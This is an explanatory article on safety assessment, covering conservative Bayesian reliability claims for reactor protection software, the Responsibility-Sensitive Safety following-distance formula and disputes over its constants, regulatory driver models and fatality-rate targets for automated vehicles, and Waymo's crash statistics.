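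Strigini and Povyakalo examined a case in which the assessor states only the probability that the program has no faults. Suppose this is 0.9, and the program then handles 1,000 demands without failure. Of 1,000 programs with the same initial probability, 900 would have no faults and would never fail. The assessor has not stated how likely the other 100 are to fail, so the calculation assumes the probability of failure on demand (pfd) that leads to the worst result.

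If these 100 programs failed on half of all demands, the tests would have exposed every one of them. If they failed once in a billion demands, nearly all would pass, but they would do almost no harm afterwards. The worst value lies in between, at about 1 in 1,000. About 37 of the 100 would then pass all the tests, leaving 937 programs in total. The average chance that one of these fails on the next demand is

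(37 × 1/1,000) / 937 ≈ 4 in 100,000

In general, if θ is the prior probability of no faults, x is the pfd of a faulty program and n is the number of clean demands, the chance of failure on the next demand is

(1 − θ) x (1 − x)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ]

and the assessor takes the value of x that makes this largest. The table gives the results for three priors.

| Prior probability of no faults | After 1,000 clean demands | After 10,000 clean demands |
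|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 in 10,000 | 2.8 in 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 in 100,000 | 3.9 in a million |
| 0.99 | 3.7 in a million | 3.7 in 10 million |

An assessor who instead began by treating every pfd as equally likely would get about 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 demands without a failure, 25 times the figure for a prior of 0.9. Raising the prior from 0.9 to 0.99 improves the result about as much as running ten times as many tests, and takes far less work. The method makes conservative assumptions about whatever the assessor does not specify, but it includes no check on the stated prior.

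The guaranteed probability that the program has no faults stays at its prior value of 0.9 however many test demands the program handles, because any faults it has might be too rare for the tests to find.

The benefit of the prior also depends on the claim. The figures in the table are average chances of failure, while ONR asks for 95 to 99% confidence that the pfd is below a limit. To claim a pfd of at most 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, an assessor with a prior of 0.9 still needs about 24,000 clean demands, roughly half of the 46,000 needed without the prior. This reduction is much smaller than a reader might expect from the table.

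### What could support a prior of 0.9

Data on faults in finished software give a rough check. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) cites a smart-card security project with 0.04 defects per 1,000 lines of code, one of the best results Ladkin knew of. At that rate, a program the size of Sizewell's primary system would have four defects on average. If defects occur at random, the chance of having none is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. For a program of 2,500 lines, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance of having none is about 90%.

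This estimate could be wrong in either direction, because many defects would never prevent a shutdown, but the recorded rate includes only the defects found. Even so, a prior of 0.9 looks reasonable for a small, exceptionally well-made program and implausible for a large one. Littlewood reached a similar view without this calculation, writing that claims of perfection for a complex system "will not be believable".

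A good development process is weaker support for a claimed failure probability. Ladkin says that nobody has shown a reliable correlation between following a process model and product quality. Littlewood adds that even good data on a process would give only the average reliability of its products, and an individual program may be worse. Formal proof is more persuasive for a small program because it addresses the absence of faults directly. But the proof can contain a mistake, or the specification may be wrong, and the assessor then knows nothing about how often the program will fail.

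A developer's record could support the prior more directly. If 29 comparable programs were all fault-free, an assessor could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such programs are fault-free, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Someone would have to establish that all 29 were fault-free and that the new program was no harder to write. Few suppliers of reactor protection systems are likely to have such a record.

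Much of the case therefore depends on expert judgement. Littlewood cites the service records of recent airliners as evidence that engineers can judge safety well. He also cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as evidence that equally competent engineers can be wrong, along with a study in which physicists were overconfident in their estimates of physical constants.

When the evidence is too weak to choose between a prior of 0.9 and one of 0.5, the assessor can do the calculation with both. After 1,000 clean demands, the chance of failure on the next one is below 1 in 1,000 with either prior, so the choice would not matter if the plant needed only that. If the plant needed 1 in 10,000, only the prior of 0.9 would support the claim, and the assessor would have to find better evidence for the prior or run more tests.

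### Failures and related tests

In Strigini and Povyakalo's case, a single failure removes the guarantee completely, even after thousands of successes. The failure proves that the program has a fault, and the assessor has said nothing about how often a faulty program fails, so the worst case is a program that fails almost every time. Salako and Muhammad, who give a general solution that allows for failures, consider this result correct because the assessor has claimed so little. To avoid it, the assessor must also state how likely the pfd is to fall within several ranges.

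The paper compares its conservative method with an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with all probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) equally likely. For a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands, the ordinary calculation requires 4,602 failure-free demands. The conservative method uses only the probabilities that the same prior gives to three ranges of pfd, and requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the assessor draws the line between the upper two ranges. Most of the apparent strength of the ordinary calculation therefore comes from the exact shape of the prior, which few assessors could defend. But the dividing line is also a choice, and moving it can change the required testing by thousands of demands.

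Salako and Muhammad also revisit what testers should do after a failure. The usual advice is to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. According to them, Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix had no effect. With the ordinary prior, one failure then raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229. If the software had failed on its hundredth demand, a tester who restarted the count would have stopped after 4,702 demands.

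All these calculations assume that the result of one test does not affect the chance of failure in another. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako (2022) extends the conservative method to assessors who doubt this assumption, and warns that in the worst case even the slightest correlation between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic. Independence is easier to defend when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them, as they may in a reactor protection system.

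## The safe following distance for automated cars

An automated car needs to leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, gave a formula for that distance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that come with a proof that a car obeying them will not cause a collision.

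"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" seeks a proof of safety because testing would take too long. It puts the fatal accident rate of human drivers at about one in a million hours and assumes that society would expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. The resulting target of one in a billion hours comes partly from aviation. The paper describes it as the probability that a wing will spontaneously detach from an aircraft, although regulators apply that figure only to an aircraft's systems. It estimates that testing a car against the target would take 30 billion miles of driving, and that engineers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the planning software.

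### Deriving the minimum gap

Suppose an automated car is travelling at speed v_r behind another car, whose speed is v_f. The car in front suddenly brakes with a deceleration of b_max, the hardest braking that the rule allows for. The automated car takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case it accelerates throughout that time at a, the highest acceleration the rule permits. It then brakes with a deceleration of at least b_min until it stops. The minimum gap follows in four steps:

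1. During the response time, the automated car travels v_r ρ + aρ²/2.
2. Its speed has then risen to v_r + aρ, so it needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop.
3. The car in front stops after v_f²/(2b_max).
4. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances.

In one line:

d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

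For example, two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the one in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared (b_max). The automated car behind accelerates at 3 metres per second squared (a) during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared (b_min). It travels 15.4 metres before it brakes and 124 metres while braking. The car in front stops within 56.3 metres, so the gap has to be about 83 metres.

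### What the proof covers

When the gap shrinks to the minimum, RSS requires what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a *proper response*. The automated car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped.

The proof covers the journey one episode at a time. The car sets off with a safe gap, and no collision can happen while the gap remains safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car starts the proper response at that moment, when it still has exactly the room the formula requires. The episode ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the car at a standstill, and the same argument applies to the next episode.

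This shows that the automated car will not hit the car in front, as long as that car never brakes harder than b_max and never drives backwards. With similar rules for sideways movement, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, no cars will collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a computer-checked proof of the following-distance rule, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. Checking the proof by computer makes a mistake in the reasoning much less likely.

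Nobody can prove that an automated car will never be in a collision, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot escape if another car steers into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never *causes* an accident, and they hold a car responsible if it failed to respond properly.

The constants also determine who is to blame. Suppose b_max is 8 m/s², and the driver in front brakes at 9 m/s² because a child has run into the road. If the automated car kept the minimum gap of 83 metres, responded properly and still hit the car in front, the other driver would be responsible under RSS for braking too hard. If b_max were 10 m/s², the minimum gap would be 94 metres, so the automated car would have been following too closely and the same collision would be its fault.

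### How much the constants decide

The table gives the minimum gap for four sets of constants. In every case, both cars travel at 30 metres a second, with a = 3 and b_max = 8. The last column shows how many cars an hour could pass along one lane if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Response time (s) | b_min (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 111 | 930 |
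| 0.5 | 4 | 83 | 1,230 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 42 | 2,310 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 5 | 10,940 |

The theorem holds in every row, so the proof is as valid for a 5-metre gap at 108 km/h as for a 111-metre gap, though hardly anyone would consider 5 metres safe at that speed. The 5-metre gap is safe if the automated car always reacts within a tenth of a second and always brakes at 7.9 m/s² or harder, and if the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², but the proof does not make these conditions any more likely to hold.

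The proof assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, meaning that the automated car may brake less hard than the car in front. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines cases where this assumption fails. The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before they stop. For example, if the automated car brakes at 8 and the car in front at 4, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the automated car may still be accelerating for half a second while the other slows down, so it needs about 2.4 metres. The paper adds a second calculation for such cases.

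A false assumption can have much worse consequences. If the automated car keeps the 83-metre gap but the car in front brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 8, the car in front stops in almost 19 metres less. If the automated car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it will hit the stationary car at about 44 km/h. If it holds its speed during the response time and brakes at 6 m/s², it will stop with about 31 metres to spare. Conservative assumptions about the automated car can therefore make up for an optimistic one about the car in front. But a manufacturer who relies on this spare room to allow for hard braking ahead cannot also rely on it to allow for worn brakes on the automated car.

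The response time matters most at high speed. In the 83-metre example, another tenth of a second adds about 5.5 metres to the gap. If a car relies on remote computers for some of its driving functions, a slow connection could cause such a delay. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to assess such arrangements.

### Where the starting values came from

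Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the constants open and argued that regulators should set them, because these values determine what a driver may assume about other people. They also explained why the most cautious value of b_max, infinity, would not work. An automated car would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, which would increase the gap in the example from 83 metres to 139 and prevent traffic from flowing normally.

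Engineers who wanted to use the formula needed values before any regulator had chosen them. Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, released a software library for RSS and explained its initial values in *Parameter Discussion*. It assumed a response time of 2 seconds for human drivers, which it called a common-sense value, and 1 second for the automated car. The braking values of 4 and 8 came from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. Intel noted that modern cars can brake at up to 12, and questioned whether anyone could or should forbid drivers to brake as hard as their cars allow. It called all the values suggestions open for discussion.

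At 50 km/h, Intel's values give a minimum gap of about 41 metres. The customary distance in Germany, in metres, is half the speed in km/h, or 25 metres at that speed. Intel compared its calculations with this custom and concluded that the constants might need adjusting to allow reasonable driving.

For sideways movement, Intel worked backwards from the result it needed. Two cars 2 metres wide, each in the middle of a lane 3 metres wide, have half a metre between their sides and the line that separates them. If the rule assumed that either could swerve sharply, they could never drive past each other. Intel therefore limited sideways acceleration to 0.2 metres per second squared and assumed sideways braking of at least 0.8. A car that drifts for 2 seconds at the first value and then corrects at the second moves

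0.2 × 2²/2 + 0.4²/(2 × 0.8) = 0.5 metres

which is exactly the room available. Intel acknowledged that cars can physically accelerate sideways much faster. Its limit describes how drivers have to behave if cars are to use adjacent lanes under RSS, so it is weak evidence about how they do behave.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses ordinary driving to argue for reasonable assumptions over worst-case ones. Drivers do not expect the car ahead to brake like a race car. If they left enough room for that, they would be safe but would hold up traffic and annoy everyone behind them.

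This is a good argument for limiting what a driver has to prepare for, but it does not separate two meanings of b_max. If a regulator sets b_max at 8, the number is a rule about how much braking a following driver must allow for. It is also a prediction that the car in front will not brake harder than 8, and Intel's figure of 12 for modern cars shows that the prediction can be false. The rule is enough to clear the automated car of blame for a collision, but being sure there will be no collision also requires the prediction to be true.

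### Fitting the constants to recorded traffic

Researchers have tried to replace the rules of thumb with data. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety in freeway car-following scenarios* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses 6,146 cases of one car following another on freeways, including 223 in which the drivers came close to a crash. The cases come from a study of everyday driving in Shanghai. The researchers put the RSS distance into two programs that control a car's speed and compared the results with how the human drivers had driven.

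Researchers who tested Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) with two programs considered its original formula for following distance too conservative, mainly because it assumes that the automated car is always accelerating at the maximum allowed rate. They replaced this constant with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, or zero if it was slowing down, and added a small gap for cars at a standstill. With the modified formula, the cars drove faster on average and followed more closely. In most of the near-crashes, one program raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds, and the other from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe.

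In the example at 30 metres a second, setting the acceleration to zero reduces the gap from 83 to 71 metres, or from 111 to 86 metres with a response time of 1 second. Intel had considered a similar change and decided against it. The software would have to account for every acceleration, including unintended ones such as a car gathering speed downhill. A regulator might also require the full distance regardless of the car's planned acceleration. The modified formula shortens the gap by replacing a conservative constant with the assumption that the car will not accelerate harder in the next moment than it did in the last.

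The near-crashes are useful evidence that RSS would help in situations that human drivers handled badly, but weaker evidence for any particular value of b_max. To choose one, researchers would have to know how often cars brake harder than 8, and 223 near-crashes may include few such cases or none. If one hard stop in 1,000 exceeded the limit, there would be an 80% chance that none of the 223 did.

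Other researchers set the constants by optimisation. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety based on Naturalistic Driving Data* (2021) describes a method that uses both safe and dangerous driving, so it does not need many crashes, and evaluates it on recordings from Los Angeles. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites another study that selected the constants for both directions of movement from highD, a set of recordings of German motorway traffic. Recorded traffic can show how many harmless and dangerous situations each set of constants would misclassify, but somebody still has to decide how many harmless situations the formula may class as dangerous in order to catch one more dangerous one.

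A more recent approach varies the constants with the situation. *SafeCast* (2025), a model that forecasts how the vehicles around an automated car will move, estimates their braking and acceleration limits from their recorded movements but keeps a chosen reaction time (0.8 seconds on highways). Estimating the limits should make the forecasts more realistic, because a lorry on a wet road cannot brake as hard as a sports car on a dry one. Calculating a following distance in the same way would be risky, because a driver who never had to brake harder than 5 m/s² in the recordings may be able to brake at 8 m/s². With b_max at 5 m/s², the minimum gap in the example falls to 49 metres, about 34 metres less than the car would need if that driver braked at 8 m/s².

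Whether the formula is too cautious also depends on its purpose. *ScenePilot* (2026), a system that generates difficult test scenarios for automated cars, accepts that a conservative distance is desirable on the road. For testing, however, it looks for situations in which a car could physically avoid a crash but its driving software fails to do so. The original formula can classify a situation as unsafe even when the car has plenty of room to stop, so *ScenePilot* uses a version based on the vehicles' physical limits.

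The effect on traffic also depends on the constants. A lane can carry about 1,660 cars an hour if they are 5 metres long, travel at 30 metres a second and follow the two-second rule. With the RSS distance, it can carry only 930 if the response time is 1 second and b_min is 4 m/s², but 2,310 if they are 0.5 seconds and 6 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claimed in a follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), that their approach could eliminate accidents without compromising traffic flow, provided everyone complied. Judging by these figures, that is possible only if cars respond quickly and brake hard reliably.

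### What IEEE 2846 asks for

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) addressed these assumptions in its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846. *Overview of P2846* (2022), by the standard's working group, illustrates them with a pedestrian beside a road. An approaching driver could assume that the pedestrian might jump in front of the car at any moment, but drivers normally rely on experience to judge what is reasonably foreseeable.

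The standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must consider in a set of driving scenarios, but it does not fix their values. Two developers could both consider how hard the car in front may brake, with one choosing a maximum of 6 m/s² and the other 10 m/s². With the other constants from the first example, their cars would follow at 64 and 94 metres.

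Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method. They defined the scenarios, worked out which features of other road users' motion mattered for safety, and expressed their assumptions about that motion as numerical bounds.

IEEE has since published a companion document, IEEE 3321, on how to choose the values (IEEE, 2024). It describes ways to identify reasonably foreseeable values, update them as a situation develops, and check them by analysing how the safety model behaves when it uses them. This check is sensible, since an assumption that brings traffic to a halt needs another look. But relaxing an assumption because the resulting gap is inconvenient adds no evidence about how hard cars brake.

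IEEE's working group states that following the companion document does not guarantee that the overall system is safe. An amendment to the original standard, which IEEE lists as approved in 2025, was intended to cover more scenarios and types of road user. It adds to the things developers must make assumptions about and leaves them to justify each value.

### Friction, slopes, brakes and sensors

Koopman and colleagues raised the most detailed objections to the formula's inputs. Their paper was part of a joint project to check and improve RSS. Intel funded it and employed Jack Weast, one of the three co-authors, so the criticism came partly from RSS's supporters. The three confirmed the formula for common situations and focused on whether anyone could know the values to put into it.

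The braking constants depend on the grip between tyres and road. On a slippery road, a car that can brake at 4 m/s² on the level can brake at only about 3 m/s² on a 10% descent, because gravity pulls it forwards. If b_min falls from 4 to 3 m/s² while the car in front can still brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap rises from 83 to about 124 metres. Bends have a similar effect, since tyres that are turning a car have less grip left for braking.

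A slippery road is not always a problem for the formula. If both cars can brake at only 4 m/s², the minimum gap is about 27 metres, because the car in front also takes longer to stop. The danger is greatest when the two cars have different grip. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes hard on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice. An average measurement of the road's grip would not show this difference.

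The condition of the cars is also uncertain. The car in front may have better brakes or tyres than it was built with. The automated car's own brakes may be worn, wet or overheated, so its manufacturer cannot treat b_min as a fixed property of the model. The assumptions fail altogether if a boulder falls on to the road and stops the car in front faster than any brakes could, or if another car cuts into the gap.

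Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already answered part of this in 2017 by allowing different constants for wet roads, ice and snow. This helps if the automated car has identified the road surface, but not if it detects a patch of ice only when it brakes.

Errors in perception change the calculated gap. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 1 metre a second in the 83-metre example, the gap will be almost 4 metres too short. Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of bad measurements always has some probability of causing a crash. Taking more measurements could reduce that probability, but perhaps not to one in a billion hours, because the car has to react so quickly.

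Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately from the driving rules. They propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate a rate of one in a billion. This claim depends on the systems failing independently, but heavy snow could make a camera and a laser sensor fail together. In *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Wu and colleagues object that RSS leaves out perception risks, and propose constants that adapt to them.

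#### Dividing the road into narrower conditions

Koopman and colleagues rejected two simple remedies. One is to put probability distributions into the formula, which could remove much of the benefit of having a proof. The other is to pick a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, which they say "simply buries the problem". To show how much the answer can vary, they calculated the gap for two cars travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds. The table gives some of their results in metres. Braking is in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared.

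| Braking of the automated car | Car in front: up to 0.3 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | Above 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 621.0 | 695.3 | 727.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 g | 5.2 | 70.3 | 102.2 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 2.2 | 40.5 | 72.4 |

Each gap is for the worst case within its ranges. Since "above 1 g" has no upper limit, the last column amounts to assuming that the car in front stops instantly. No driver would tolerate a 727-metre gap on a dry summer road, but a 40-metre gap could be fatal on ice.

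One solution is to divide the conditions in which a car may operate into many small sets, such as flat dry roads or hills with patches of ice. Engineers prove the car safe within each set, using the worst values the set allows. The car then estimates which set it is in from weather reports, maps and its own sensors. It might switch to a more cautious set before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice. It could also test its brakes gently from time to time to check that they still work as well as assumed.

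This makes the uncertainty easier to examine, although Koopman and colleagues concede that it might look like moving the uncertainty around. An assessor can ask how often the car selects the wrong set and what happens when it does. A car that mistakes an icy road for a dry one may keep a gap of 40.5 metres when it needs 695.3. The proof would still be correct for the set the car selected, so the safety of the journey would depend on an error rate that somebody has to measure.

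## How safe an automated car must be: the model driver and the crash rate

The formula for a safe following distance covers one part of driving, but a regulator who approves an automated car has to decide how safe the whole car must be. One way is to require the car to avoid any crash that a good human driver would have avoided. A United Nations regulation on motorway driving describes this driver by a reaction time and a braking force. Another way is to limit the rate at which people die. A European Union regulation on driverless vehicles suggests a limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation.

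### The competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping systems, which take over driving on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original text, which MarkLines reproduces, limited them to 60 km/h, but the limit is now 130 km/h. These systems must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Regulators judge what is preventable by what "a competent and careful human driver" could prevent.

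An annex contains two mathematical models of this driver as guidance for three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one. An engineer simulates the situation with the model driver driving the car. If the model driver avoids a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system has to avoid it too. If the model driver crashes, the system only has to make the collision less severe.

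Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, set out the values in the first model. When another car cuts in, the model driver:

- ignores sideways movement of up to 0.375 metres from the centre of the other car's lane
- then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking
- brakes only if the cars would collide in less than 2 seconds at their current speeds
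- reaches a deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds and holds it

Suppose a car is travelling 10 metres a second (36 km/h) faster than a car that swings into its path. The model driver closes the gap by 11.5 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking, and by another 9.5 metres before the two speeds match. A collision is therefore preventable only if the gap is at least about 21 metres when the other car moves out of its normal position. Changing the reaction time by a tenth of a second changes the required gap by a metre.

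The regulation contains no source or reason for these values, although the Japanese car industry has published some background to them. The values need no source as a rule about which crashes a manufacturer must prevent, since regulators can set that standard where they like. But describing the model driver as "competent and careful" is also a claim about people, which researchers can test.

### Comparing the models with real drivers

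Olleja and colleagues tested the model driver with recordings from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove their cars for up to two years. They started with 685 cases in which another car had cut in dangerously. Only three ended in a crash. They reviewed 209 of the cases and kept 38, all near-crashes. They left out cases in which the driver was distracted or had steered away, because the model driver is attentive and can only brake.

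For each case they reconstructed how both cars had moved, removed the human driver's braking and let the model driver take over. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

They did the same with the regulation's second model, the fuzzy safety model, which researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre developed. This model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger, instead of waiting for the other car to cross a fixed threshold. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared as a precaution and up to 6 when a collision is imminent.

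| | Fixed-threshold model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model braked later than the human driver in 27 of 34 cases. In the earlier example, a driver who started braking half a second sooner would need a gap of about 16 metres instead of 21. If that delay is typical, judging an automated car by the model excuses collisions that many ordinary drivers would have avoided.

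The model driver brakes late because it reacts in the same way however quickly the other car moves across. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. If the car drifts sideways at 0.5 metres a second, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the model driver starts braking, compared with 1.25 metres if it swerves at 1.5 metres a second. In all three of the model's crashes, the other car had moved sideways relatively fast.

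With only 24 dangerous cases, three crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The human drivers had no crashes because the sample contained only near-crashes. Excluding crashes probably matters little, since only three of the original 685 cases were crashes and the difference in timing does not depend on it. The drivers were unusually young, with 66% under 35, compared with 32% of American licence holders. Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average drivers than to careful ones. A model of a careful driver ought to have braked earlier than these people, so the comparison, if anything, favours the first model.

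The fuzzy model has the opposite weakness. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. Its developers had already found that, in recordings of everyday motorway traffic, it often brakes for cars that never leave their lane. Early braking can make the standard unfair, even though it looks like a conservative choice. If the other car wobbles slightly and then cuts in a second later, the fuzzy model may have slowed at the wobble and avoided a crash that no careful driver could have avoided. An automated car would then fail for not matching it.

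The simulated situations also rest on assumptions. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises the regulation for describing all three types of situation with a particular set of parameters without further consideration. The paper tests the driver models on both recorded traffic and the same events reduced to those parameters. Even a well-validated driver model could misclassify crashes if the simulated cut-ins differ from real ones.

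#### A dividing line based on the machine

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that need no driver, bases part of its dividing line on what a machine can do. A driverless car has to avoid hitting a car that cuts in if the time to collision is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the driverless car's braking (6 metres per second squared), ρ is the time the car takes to start braking (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the result is 1.08 seconds, or a gap of about 11 metres. The measurement starts when the other car is 30 centimetres into the lane, and the rule applies only if that car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

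If the vehicle carries standing passengers, β falls to 2.4 and the minimum gap at which it must avoid a collision rises to about 22 metres. The rule therefore allows collisions that a vehicle with seated and belted passengers would have to avoid, presumably because hard braking would injure people who are standing.

A manufacturer may depart from these parameters, but must document its assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service. This condition is sensible because it obliges somebody to keep checking an assumed value after approval.

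### One death in 10 million hours

The same regulation gives the death rate only in a footnote. The main text requires the manufacturer to define its own criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art. The footnote adds that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" when automated vehicles enter the market, and describes the figure as indicative. A manufacturer may use another measure or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

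The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes an accident rate per hour as the validation target that the regulation defines, which makes the footnote sound more binding than it is. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended other parts of the regulation in March 2026 and left the figure unchanged.

According to the footnote, the number is based on current accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. The footnote does not include the calculation, so a reader cannot tell how much each type of vehicle counted towards the number or whether the Commission made the limit stricter than the average. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published an interpretation of the regulation with an appendix on safety targets.

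Other estimates of human driving give quite different rates. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the mid-2010s. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3 million hours, so the Commission's figure would be roughly three times stricter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed an even higher rate for human drivers, but their target for automated cars, one death in a billion hours, is 100 times stricter than the Commission's.

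Because the limit is set per hour instead of per mile, it also allows slower vehicles to cause more deaths over the same distance. If both just meet the limit, a shuttle that averages 20 km/h causes five deaths per billion kilometres, while a car that averages 100 km/h causes one. A passenger who takes the shuttle therefore accepts five times the risk for the same journey.

#### What would demonstrate it

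By the failure-free bound, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. One death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. Since 2022 the EU has allowed manufacturers to register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year under its small-series scheme. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running 10 hours a day, would take five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. The Commission has begun to lift the cap, starting with cars that park themselves.

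The footnote suggests applying the criterion at market introduction, when nobody can have such a record. A manufacturer therefore has to argue indirectly, and the regulation provides for this through scenario tests, simulations whose credibility somebody must assess, an audit of the company's safety management, and reports from vehicles in service. None of these directly measures a rate of one in 10 million. The figure is useful for dividing an allowance between possible causes of death, as aircraft designers do with 10⁻⁹, but experience has not shown that an approved vehicle meets it.

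### What driverless fleets have recorded

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to distance. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the American average of the time:

3 / (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

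A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to drive 275 million miles. Good cars could also easily fail the test. A car with half the human fatality rate has only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A manufacturer with strong prior evidence could claim more from the same distance, as assessors do when they apply conservative Bayesian inference to reactor software. It would have to justify that evidence separately.

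Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, slightly less than the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated.

#### From minor crashes to serious ones

Minor crashes are more common than serious ones, so researchers could draw conclusions about them first. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, which was enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often less severe events occurred.

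Later studies used longer records. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises a comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when the researchers compared Waymo only with recent cars that have driver-assistance systems. This comparison is a useful check because the average human-driven car is older and lacks some of this equipment.

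The third study, a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, separated the crashes by type. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes fell by 96% (95% confidence interval: 87 to 99%), according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that serious injuries were 85% less frequent.

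Waymo now publishes updated comparisons on its website, using the same general methods. The table gives the results for all 271.3 million miles. The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo reports. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
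|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

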